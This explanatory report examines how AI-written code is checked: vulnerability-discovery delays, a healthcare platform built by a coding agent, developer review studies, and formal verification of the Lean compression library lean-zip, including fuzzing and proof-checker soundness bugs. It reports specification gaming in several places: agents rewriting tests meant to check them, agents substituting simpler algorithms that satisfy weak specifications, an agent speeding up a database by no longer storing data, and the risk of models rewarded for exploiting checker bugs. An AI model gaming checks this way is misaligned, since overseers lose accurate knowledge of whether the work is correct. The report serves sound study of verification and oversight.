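Other measurements also give averages of several years. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found averages from 847 to 1,473 days across different collections of open-source packages. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gave a typical figure of 218 weeks before disclosure but warned that this was probably too long. It counted from the oldest version an advisory listed as affected, and advisories often list every earlier version without anyone having checked when the flaw began.

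### What the radar could see in less than a year

The radar's count of 74 covers about 0.9 years. To estimate how many flaws could have appeared in that time, suppose that:

- developers committed AI-written code at a steady rate throughout the 0.9 years, and none before;
- the code contained flaws at a constant rate;
- the time until discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, as in human-written code;
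- people eventually find every flaw, and the radar counts it at once.

A flaw in code that is *a* years old has come to light with probability 1 − e^(−a/4). At the end of the window, the code's age is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 years. The share of flaws that have appeared is therefore the average of this probability over those ages:

F = (1/0.9) × ∫ (1 − e^(−a/4)) da, from a = 0 to 0.9

F = 1 − (4/0.9) × (1 − e^(−0.9/4))

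F ≈ 1 − 4.444 × 0.2015 ≈ 0.10

Only about 10% of the eventual flaws have appeared. Dividing the average age of a line of code, 0.45 years, by the mean latency of 4 years gives a similar figure, about 11%. The result depends strongly on the mean latency.

| Mean time until discovery | Share of flaws found by the end of 0.9 years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% |
| 2 years, about the average in Chromium | 19% |
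| 4 years, about the average across all the CVEs studied | 10% |
| 7 years, about the average in OpenSSL | 6% |

If flaws take a mean of four years to appear, the 78 on the dashboard would be the first of about 750 in code that developers had already committed. Zhao's estimate of 400 to 700 concerns a separate problem, flaws that are already public but can't be linked to AI. If developers stopped adding AI-written code at the end of the window, it would take more than two more years for half of the flaws in that code to appear.

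The steady rate is the least realistic assumption because the use of coding agents grew quickly. If the amount of new AI-written code doubled every three months, more of that code would be very recent, and only about 7% of the flaws would have appeared.

A short window also makes flaws seem to appear faster than they do, because no flaw introduced during the 0.9 years can have a recorded latency longer than that. Under the original assumptions, the flaws found so far would have taken an average of three and a half months to appear, although the mean for all flaws is four years.

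The mean may be much shorter for some AI-written software. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a critical post on a security blog, OpenClaw accumulated 433 CVEs in the five months after its launch in November 2025. If the four-year mean applied and developers had written the code evenly over those months, these would be about 5% of its flaws, which would total more than 8,000. More likely, OpenClaw's popularity attracted an unusual number of people looking for flaws. The same flaws in a little-used program might go unnoticed for years.

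### What a low or rising count means

Zhao told The Register that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had really caused only 74 of about 50,000 published vulnerabilities, Zhao argued, its code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code. The team doesn't believe AI code is that much safer, and thinks it has missed most of the cases.

Zhao is right that the low count doesn't show that AI-written code is safe. The delay in finding flaws could explain much of the low count. Most flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026 were probably in code that was already years old. If people introduce flaws at a steady rate and find them after four years on average, only about 10% of the flaws published during the window will also have been introduced in it. An AI tool that wrote 4% of the new code and introduced flaws at the same rate as people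 would then account for about 0.4% of published flaws. That lies between the radar's 0.17% of all advisories and 0.7% of traceable ones. The comparison is crude, partly because Claude Code's share of commits was lower earlier in the window and other tools were also in use. Even so, one might expect a count this low if AI-written code were about as flawed as human code.

The rise in cases is just as hard to interpret. The radar found about 18 cases in 2025, then six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Developers were committing much more AI-written code, but the count would have risen even without that increase, because each month adds new flaws while people are still finding those from earlier months. Under the steady-rate assumptions above, people would discover about twice as many flaws in the tenth month as in the fifth.

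People were also finding more flaws of every kind, partly with AI tools that search old code. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that March and April 2026 had the most CVEs since the catalogue began in 1999. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the year's total was running more than 46% above an expert forecast, because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 2,500 high-severity and critical CVEs in July, about five times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. More searching shortens the time flaws stay hidden in both human-written and AI-written code, so the four-year average may already be out of date.

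A single project or a change of method can also move such a small count. OpenClaw, which did not exist until November 2025, accounted for about 20 of the first 74 cases. According to project notes for the *Vibe Security Radar*, one AI investigator replaced an earlier vote among three models. Unless the team rechecked all the older cases the same way, some of the change between months may come from the new method.

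To find out whether AI-written code is less secure, researchers would need to compare flaws per line in AI and human code of the same age, in similar projects that people had searched equally hard. They would also need to allow for flaws that many projects share. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which suggests that the projects got it from the same models. Once people find such a flaw in one project, they can search for it in thousands of others, so cases that would otherwise have appeared over many years may all become public within weeks. The estimate that 10% of flaws have appeared is an average, and when projects share flaws, the true figure could be much lower until somebody finds the first example.

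## A healthcare platform whose operator could not review its code

One healthcare practice runs its scheduling, payroll and note-taking software on a platform written by a coding agent. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering. She could not have written the platform herself, or realistically checked it by reading all of its code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) examined how she kept control of it. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and studied six months of project records, including decision logs, audit reports and incident notes. They checked her account against the records where they could.

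Programmers have stopped reading a kind of code before. In the 1950s, the FORTRAN compiler began translating programs into machine instructions, and checking every instruction by hand became impractical. Over the following decades, engineers turned to standard test suites, comparisons between compilers, and proofs. Ferris and Bonilla use this precedent cautiously because a compiler translates exact instructions, whereas a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means and may rewrite the tests meant to check its work.

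The operator described each feature she wanted and approved or changed the agent's plan before it wrote any code. Automated tests then checked the result, and a second agent, which had not seen the development conversation, reviewed it. The operator then tried the feature on a private test copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question separately and compared their answers. The coding agents had no access to the practice's real data.

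This worked well for anything she could see, such as a page or a booking process. The clearest failures occurred where she relied on other software to report what she could not see, such as whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished.

### When the checks failed

| What happened | Why it misled the operator | What to ask about any check |
|---|---|---|
| Several monitors confirmed steps in the backup process but not that a usable backup existed | The steps had taken place | Does it test the outcome, or something easier to measure? |
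| An audit stopped running | It reported no failure | Is there evidence that it ran? |
| A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result | Missing checks dropped out of the total | Do missing results stay visible? |
| A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it | The monitor reported a fault that did not exist | How much harm can it do when it is wrong? |

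The fourth incident did the most damage because the repairs disrupted the practice's operations, but it was also the easiest to notice. The other three produced reassuring results, which can keep a defect hidden for longer. An unusable backup does no harm until the practice loses its data and tries to restore it, and until then a monitor that reports success gives everyone a reason not to test it. The pass rate could also mislead. If 10 of 100 checks crashed before reporting and the other 90 passed, the report would show 100%.

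When the operator confirmed a problem, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and record any lesson for later sessions. Where appropriate, the agent also added a test to catch the problem if it came back. She told Ferris and Bonilla that she didn't trust a test just because it passed. The project therefore checked its tests by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the test failed.

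Ferris and Bonilla do not say what repair followed each incident, but their questions suggest better checks. A regular trial restore would test the backup itself, and a report could divide the number of passes by the number of checks that should have run. A monitor could alert the operator and leave the repair to her.

The operator delegated the writing of code and much of its technical review, but she kept the decisions that had lasting effects. She chose which lessons entered the rulebook that the agent reread at the start of each session, and nothing reached the live platform without her approval. She could make these decisions without understanding every line of code, but she had to know what each check had examined and what its result could prove, so each reviewing agent she added gave her more to judge.

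### What one case can show

The case proves that these failures can happen on a working platform, which is reason enough for anyone with a similar one to look for them. It can't show how common they are. It also can't show that the operator's methods reduced the number of defects, because there was no comparable platform that didn't use those methods. The operator had designed the process she described, which may have made her account too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla tried to limit this by concentrating on documented failures.

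The platform's checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%) from four outside sources on security, including US health-privacy rules, that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. This is impressive for an operator without training, though the models may have learned these public standards during training. An item also counted as covered if a check for it existed, but the existence of a check, like that of the backup monitors, doesn't show that it works.

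Some defects would probably get past all of these safeguards. Suppose the practice must keep patient records for ten years, but the agent misunderstands and writes a program that deletes them after six. Tests based on the same misunderstanding would pass, and the operator would see nothing wrong on the test copy. The project turns failures into tests, but that wouldn't help because the first failure wouldn't occur for six years.

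The reviewing agent might miss the error too, because it used models from the same family as the agent that wrote the code and could have the same blind spots. Even a different model would struggle if nothing in the code looked wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which a function used the wrong convention for estimating a rate between two known values. In all five attempts, the AI reviewer flagged something else and marked the function correct.

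The operator is well placed to prevent this kind of defect, because she doesn't need to know how to program to know how long the practice must keep its records. If she writes that rule down, the agents can check the code against it, but they may miss violations of rules she doesn't think to write down.

### What trained developers do

Formal training would have solved only part of the operator's problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. Of 201 respondents, 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty with large or multi-file changes.

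The volume of code alone can make full review impossible. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer who produced a few hundred lines a week before adopting agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 afterward. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 50 hours to read 15,000 lines.

Most of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed had not given up on reading code, and about half said that they carefully reviewed most or all of it. They also used other methods:

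- 63% compared the output with the requirements.
- 56% inspected the lines that had changed, and 53% concentrated on understanding the agent's approach.
- 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.
- 63% required a warning or an approval before the agent did anything risky, and 53% restricted what it could access.
- 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes.

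These methods resemble the healthcare operator's, but approval is often a weak check. Agents ask permission for actions such as running a command or connecting to an outside service, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was almost as high among those who reviewed code carefully (61%) as among the others (67%). Developers working on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

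The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Public project records give a partial check. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human pull requests. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked for the work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

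Some reviewers save time by choosing which changes to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. They were more willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope and came with an explanation, evidence beyond automated tests and a named owner.

### How many known defects people catch

To measure how well people review code, researchers have to plant defects and count how many of them people find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who knew Python, mostly at an intermediate level. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as billing and scheduling. Two were correct, two had obvious faults that made the supplied tests fail, and two had hidden faults that passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions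 that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

They found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Most of those who missed it had made some effort to check.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
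| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

One of the other two faults was in the billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed that fault. Only one of 12 fixed the other, a scheduling fault that merged back-to-back classes into one.

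Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the fault. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they recognised the fault and 5.8 when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

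Participants' success rate rose from 28% on their first three tasks to 51% on the next three, which they did after seeing their results. Some of this may have been practice, but several said that learning of a failure had made them check more carefully. Reviewers get no such feedback from a defect that stays hidden for years. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when they had done a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this result is tentative.

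Adding reviewers would help less than the average suggests, because people tend to miss the same faults. If three people each had an independent 39% chance of fixing any fault, all three would fail to fix it 22% of the time. Using the actual rate for each of the six faults raises this to 30%. All three would fail to fix the scheduling fault 77% of the time, and it would make up more than two-fifths of the remaining faults.

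The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Professionals working on their own systems have more at stake and more background knowledge than these participants, but they also have far more code to read. Reviewers can also miss faults they aren't looking for. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 14 coding sessions in which the AI's code had security problems that the task didn't mention. Only two participants caught any, one of them by asking the AI whether there were further concerns.

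Giving people something shorter to review may not help much. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are short code statements of what must be true of a program's result. Each participant judged ten AI-written assertions. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. At these rates, if one assertion in ten is wrong, an assertion that a programmer approves still has about a 7% chance of being wrong. Explanations of the assertions did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did. This matters for formal verification too, because someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

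Labelling code as AI-generated may not make reviewers more thorough either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer inspection. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the practitioners found. A second opinion from an AI model isn't a sure remedy. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped experts find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones.

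### Grading review by the consequence of failure

If people can't read all the code, they could focus on the parts where a failure would do the most harm. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a way for banks and other regulated organisations to do this. For each change, the organisation records whether the code serves a function that a regulator wants humans to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the change can be undone without harming them, and how sensitive the data is. A fixed rule then assigns the change to one of three tiers. Kang illustrates the method with an imaginary bank.

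| Change | Tier | What a person does | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold for approving loans | 1 | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the release | 4 hours |
| Add a date filter to the mobile banking app | 2 | Approves the release | 45 minutes |
| Make an internal release tool retry after an error | 3 | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem | 8 minutes |

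Kang expects 60% to 80% of changes to fall in Tier 3, and estimates that the bank would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of agents working without such controls. These figures come from a model, because no organisation has yet reported results from using the scheme. The basic idea is still sensible, because careful checking takes time and a mistake in loan approvals can hurt many more people than a mistake in an internal tool.

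Someone classifying the healthcare platform's backup monitor would probably call it an internal tool that handles no patient data and is easy to replace with an earlier version. That would put it in Tier 3, so nobody would review its code. Automated tests would confirm that it correctly reported each step of the backup. Monitoring after release would detect nothing unusual, because the tool would keep reporting success. The practice would discover the flaw when it tried to restore a backup that didn't exist.

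Kang's rule has two safeguards against misclassification. It moves a change from Tier 3 to Tier 1 if confidence in the recorded information is low, and it moves code to a higher tier if a map of the organisation's software shows a connection to a regulated function. Neither safeguard works if the person classifying the monitor is sure of the answers and the map lacks the connection. Kang acknowledges that wrong information recorded with confidence can defeat the scheme.

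The rule can also put code in the wrong tier when all the information is right. Kang describes Tier 3 as work that is low-risk in every respect, but under the published rule, sensitive data and irreversible effects raise a program's tier only if it indirectly serves customers. The backup program handles patient data, and if it fails, the loss is permanent. If the practice classed it as internal, the rule would put it in Tier 3 unless backups counted as a regulated function or the map connected them to one.

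A clean record can then make matters worse, because code can move to a less demanding tier after 20 consecutive releases without a visible problem, provided that reviewers have rejected few changes and compliance staff agree. By the rule of three, 20 clean releases are consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%, even if every failure is visible. A defect that stays hidden for years would not appear in the record.

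An organisation could look for misclassified code by choosing Tier 3 changes at random and asking someone new to classify them. If 1% were in the wrong tier, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. That person would need to find out who relies on the code and what they would lose if it quietly stopped working, which is often easier than finding a bug. For the backup monitor, asking this would quickly lead to a trial restore, which the healthcare operator could judge without reading any code.

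## A compression library that AI wrote and proved correct

When a coding agent writes more code than people can read, they can ask it to prove that the code works and have a machine check the proof. This is called formal verification, and until recently it took so much expert labour that few software projects used it.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an early sign that AI could do this work. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. In an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, as lean-zip.

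Claude had no special training in proving theorems and received little human guidance. It wrote a readable implementation of the zlib format in Lean. The code passed the original library's tests, and Claude then stated and proved theorems about it. When de Moura described the experiment in February 2026, work had begun on a faster version and on a proof that it always gives the same results as the readable one.

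### How a proof can cover every input

lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression setting, and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original data.

Testing could never establish this, because there are more than 10^240 different files of just 100 bytes and no computer could try them all. A proof avoids the problem because it is based on the code itself and doesn't require running it.

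Adam Langley's decompressor for another format, Zstandard, contains a small example. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), Langley explains a line that reads the first byte of a block of data. If the block were empty, a program in C might read whatever happened to be in memory at that point. Lean accepts the line only with a proof that the block contains something:

1. The program reaches this line only if the block is of the type that repeats a single byte.
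2. By definition, a block of this type has a stored size of exactly one byte.
3. The function that reads the block either returns exactly the number of bytes requested or stops with an error.
4. The block therefore contains one byte, so a first byte exists.

None of these steps depends on the rest of the file, so the conclusion holds for every file. A proof can cover data of any length by induction. It shows that a property holds for empty data, and that if the property holds for data of a given length, it still holds after adding another byte.

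Lean's *kernel*, a program of a few thousand lines, checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. People therefore don't have to trust Claude or read its proof, but they do have to read the theorem and the definitions it relies on.

The one-gigabyte limit comes from a budget of steps that Claude used in constructing the proof and has nothing to do with compression. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. Even a short theorem is easy to overstate in a summary. In March 2026, when this theorem still had its fixed limit, a slide in de Moura's *Lean* (2026) described the code as proved for every possible input. By June, slides from Lean showed a revised theorem in which the user sets a maximum output size and the guarantee covers any data up to that size.

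### What the theorem leaves out

The main theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. It leaves open:

- what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file;
- how much time and memory the library uses;
- whether the compressed data is any smaller than the original.

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, although they would compress nothing. Other evidence rules this out for lean-zip, because it passed zlib's tests and Claude also proved theorems about parts of the compression method. But a buyer who saw only the main theorem could not rule it out.

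Memory use is a more practical concern, because a small compressed file can expand into an enormous one. The documentation for kim-em's *lean-zip* warns that the library sets no limit on total output when a program decompresses data piece by piece, so programs that handle files from strangers have to track the total themselves.

### 106 million attempts to break it

In April 2026, the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, mainly by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports the results.

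Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, along with tools that detect misuse of memory. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known kinds of zlib vulnerability. In about 106 million executions, it found four inputs that caused crashes, and Gopinathan describes two underlying flaws.

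| Part of the program | Did the proofs cover it? | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | No memory flaw |
| Archive reader | No | A tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash |
| Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses | No, the proofs assumed that it worked | A buffer overflow, which can let an attacker overwrite memory |

The clean result for compression and decompression is probably due more to the language than to the main theorem. Lean requires programs to handle array accesses safely, even if nobody proves anything else about them. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes and might have missed a file that decompressed into the wrong text, so the theorem is better evidence that the output is right.

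### A missing specification

A ZIP archive stores compressed files together with their names and sizes. To extract a file, lean-zip's archive reader looked up the file's stated size and requested that much memory, without checking whether the archive was that long. Gopinathan's agent made a 156-byte archive that claimed to contain several exabytes (several billion gigabytes), and the program crashed. Anyone who could upload such a file to a service that used lean-zip might have shut the service down, an attack called *denial of service*. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. The Heartbleed bug also came from trusting a stated length.

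This flaw did not contradict any theorem, because nobody had written one about the archive reader. If the specification had required the reader never to request more data than the archive contained, Claude could not have completed the proof without adding the check.

### The trusted computing base

The *trusted computing base* is the software and hardware that a proof relies on but does not cover. For lean-zip, it includes the kernel that checks the proof, the compilers that turn Lean code into machine instructions, the operating system and the processor. It also includes Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as obtaining memory.

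The runtime flaw was an error in simple arithmetic. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The computer held this total in 64 bits, so a total of 2^64 or more wrapped round to a small number, like a car's odometer passing its highest reading. If an archive claimed the largest possible size, 2^64 − 1, the total was:

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which became 23

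The runtime set aside about 23 bytes but allowed the program to read an almost unlimited amount into them. Any extra data would overwrite whatever came next in memory, and attackers can sometimes use such a *buffer overflow* to take control of a program. A check in the archive reader would have blocked this attack on lean-zip, but the runtime would still have been unsafe for other programs.

This common-cause flaw came from a shared foundation rather than from an AI designer. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it could affect even carefully proved programs built on Lean. Sharing a runtime also makes repair easier, because developers can correct it once and then rebuild their programs with it. Lean's developers had a fix under review when Gopinathan updated the article.

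Gopinathan compares the result with earlier tests of CompCert, a compiler for C with a formally verified core. Researchers found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in an unverified part.

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, several people objected to the article's title because the proved part of lean-zip had held. They pointed out that the theorem about compression will still be true, without correction, after developers repair the runtime and the archive reader. Gopinathan answered that users run the whole program, and that people who lose their bitcoins to a buffer overflow won't care much that it was in the runtime.

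The objection is correct about the proof, but the word "verified" can easily lead a buyer to expect more. A supplier could prevent this by stating which parts the theorems cover and what they assume.

Developers can also make the trusted computing base smaller. Lean's slides describe SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses in one of its services to protect people's privacy by adding random noise to data. Its developers wrote their own tool to translate the Lean code, so its guarantees don't depend on Lean's compiler. Others prove properties of the compiled program directly, so a compiler bug can't make the code that runs differ from the code the proof covers.

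### Bugs in the proof checkers

A bug in the kernel is potentially worse than one in the runtime, because it could let someone pass off a false theorem as proved. The kernel would only have to accept one contradiction, since any statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had easier ways to cheat.

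On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to de Moura's account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

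Lean users can protect themselves against kernel bugs by running a second checker. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in a different programming language, and it checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped. However, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's disproof, because of an unrelated bug. That bug had already been public and fixed for a week when Gopinathan reported the kernel bug.

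A person or AI system that knew about the bugs in both checkers could deliberately write a bad proof that got past both. If the bugs were independent, this would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance. The kernel ignored whatever was in the unchecked place, so Kumar's disproof could contain an expression there that got past nanoda.

Kumar believes the timing was coincidental but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that people were finding such bugs at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to help.

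Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design. In May, de Moura (2026) had listed it in *Lean* among Lean's independent kernels, but a page on a Lean website describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Running lean4lean in July would have added almost no protection against this bug.

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported a different kind of fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how the firm got Lean to accept a tiny false proof of the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text. When the part started at an extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. A Lean feature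 called native_decide lets a proof settle a step by running compiled code. Trail of Bits used both answers to prove that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the function's memory problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The fault was not in the kernel. A proof that uses native_decide adds the compiler to its trusted computing base, and Lean shows this when a user lists the proof's assumptions.

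These faults give no reason to think that published proofs are wrong. Kumar's disproof worked only because it sent a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. The September fault required a feature that leaves a visible trace. After a fix, the corrected checkers can recheck old proofs automatically, whereas people would have to reread any code they had approved by reading it.

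The faults do matter when people judge new proofs from AI systems. Developers who train a model by rewarding every proof that a checker accepts will also reward it for exploiting bugs in the checker. In the May talk, de Moura said the kernel was the one thing such a model could not fake. Kumar's disproof showed that this is true only while the kernel has no exploitable bug.

A second checker is still worth running. Lean's release notes mention kernel bugs that could get past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but not past both comparator and an outside checker such as nanoda. After the July bug, Lean (2026) advised people who check such proofs to update both Lean and nanoda, and promised to invest in more independent checkers. Agreement between checkers is strong evidence against an accidental error but weaker evidence against a proof deliberately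 built to get past them, especially if the checkers share code or one is out of date.

Checking AI-written proofs properly also takes some work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post for mathematicians, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests before relying on code that AI wrote. Nobody had yet run these tests systematically in many cases, including OpenAI's papers.

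### Who decides what to prove

Even a perfect checker can confirm only that code meets its specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Suppose a user asks an AI system to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. The system could write a program for either meaning and prove it correct.

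Sorting is a good example of how hard it is to write down even a simple intention. Suppose a program must sort the list 2, 2, 1, so the right answer is 1, 2, 2. A natural specification is that the output must be in order. But a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. Adding requirements one at a time gradually rules out the wrong answers:

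| The specification so far | A wrong answer that still meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 5, 5, 5 |
| It also uses only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It also includes every number from the input | 1, 1, 2 |
| Each number also appears as many times as in the input | None |

The final version of the specification is correct for a list of numbers but may still be inadequate for customer records. The user may want customers with the same surname to stay in their original order, which the specification doesn't require. It also doesn't limit how long the program can take.

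Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, even though a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. Automated checks found this gap, along with two other specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors.

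The checks measure whether a specification is *sound*, meaning it accepts correct answers, and *complete*, meaning it rejects wrong ones. To estimate completeness, a tester changes a correct answer in various ways and counts how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects. With the four wrong answers in the table, the first sorting specification would score 0%, and the later ones 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Researchers can do this before anybody writes the program. But the score depends on which wrong answers they try, and someone still has to supply the correct ones. Lahiri says that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right.

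Users don't always have to read mathematical notation to do this. A system called TiCoder has an AI model write several versions of a program and looks for inputs that give different results. The user then sees an example and says whether the result is what they wanted. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Still, questions about examples may suit people better than formal statements, since programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions they judged.

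An AI system may also write both the code and its specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies existing software, decides what to specify and proves it, with almost no human work. The system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three projects and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. This is useful for finding bugs, but the number of theorems doesn't show whether they cover what the users need. If an agent misread the healthcare practice's ten-year rule for keeping records as six years, it could write six years into both the program and the specification, and the proof would still succeed.

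De Moura argues that AI can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without solving the general problem, but that nobody can cheat a proof this way, because a proof covers every input. This is true if the specification is right, but if it is too weak, an agent can exploit whatever it omits. *Vero* (2026), which tests AI agents on building verified software, found five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. The simpler algorithm may be acceptable, or it may lose speed or some other quality that nobody specified. Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) describes a starker case, involving tests instead of proofs, in which an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data.

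*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes errors in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoding program was correct for only one of its possible settings. Another program put values in the wrong order when deriving a cryptographic key, yet it passed every proof. To catch such errors, the researchers had to compare results with published examples, connect the software to other working systems, and have people review the specifications. These checks are weaker than proof in other respects.

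Engineers can sometimes make a specification easier to understand by writing it as a simple program instead of abstract statements. De Moura suggests writing a slow but obviously correct version and having AI prove that a faster version always gives the same answers. Amazon does something similar for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, but compares the two versions by testing instead of proof. Cedar's developers wrote a model of it in Lean, about a tenth the size of the program that customers use, and proved properties of the model. Every night they run about 100 million random inputs through both the model and the program and compare the results, a method called *differential testing*. They can't release a new version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

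Someone still has to judge whether the simple version does what people want. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications as well as proofs, but thinks people should read the formal statement and confirm its meaning.

### What proofs cost and cover now

Before AI could help, proving a program correct usually took much more work than writing it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) puts the work on its proof at about 20 person-years. The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet.

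Individual proofs now take little time or money. Langley found that several AI models could prove four detailed properties of one part of the Zstandard decompressor in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier, and the whole decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one. Langley warns that the work may grow quickly in larger systems.

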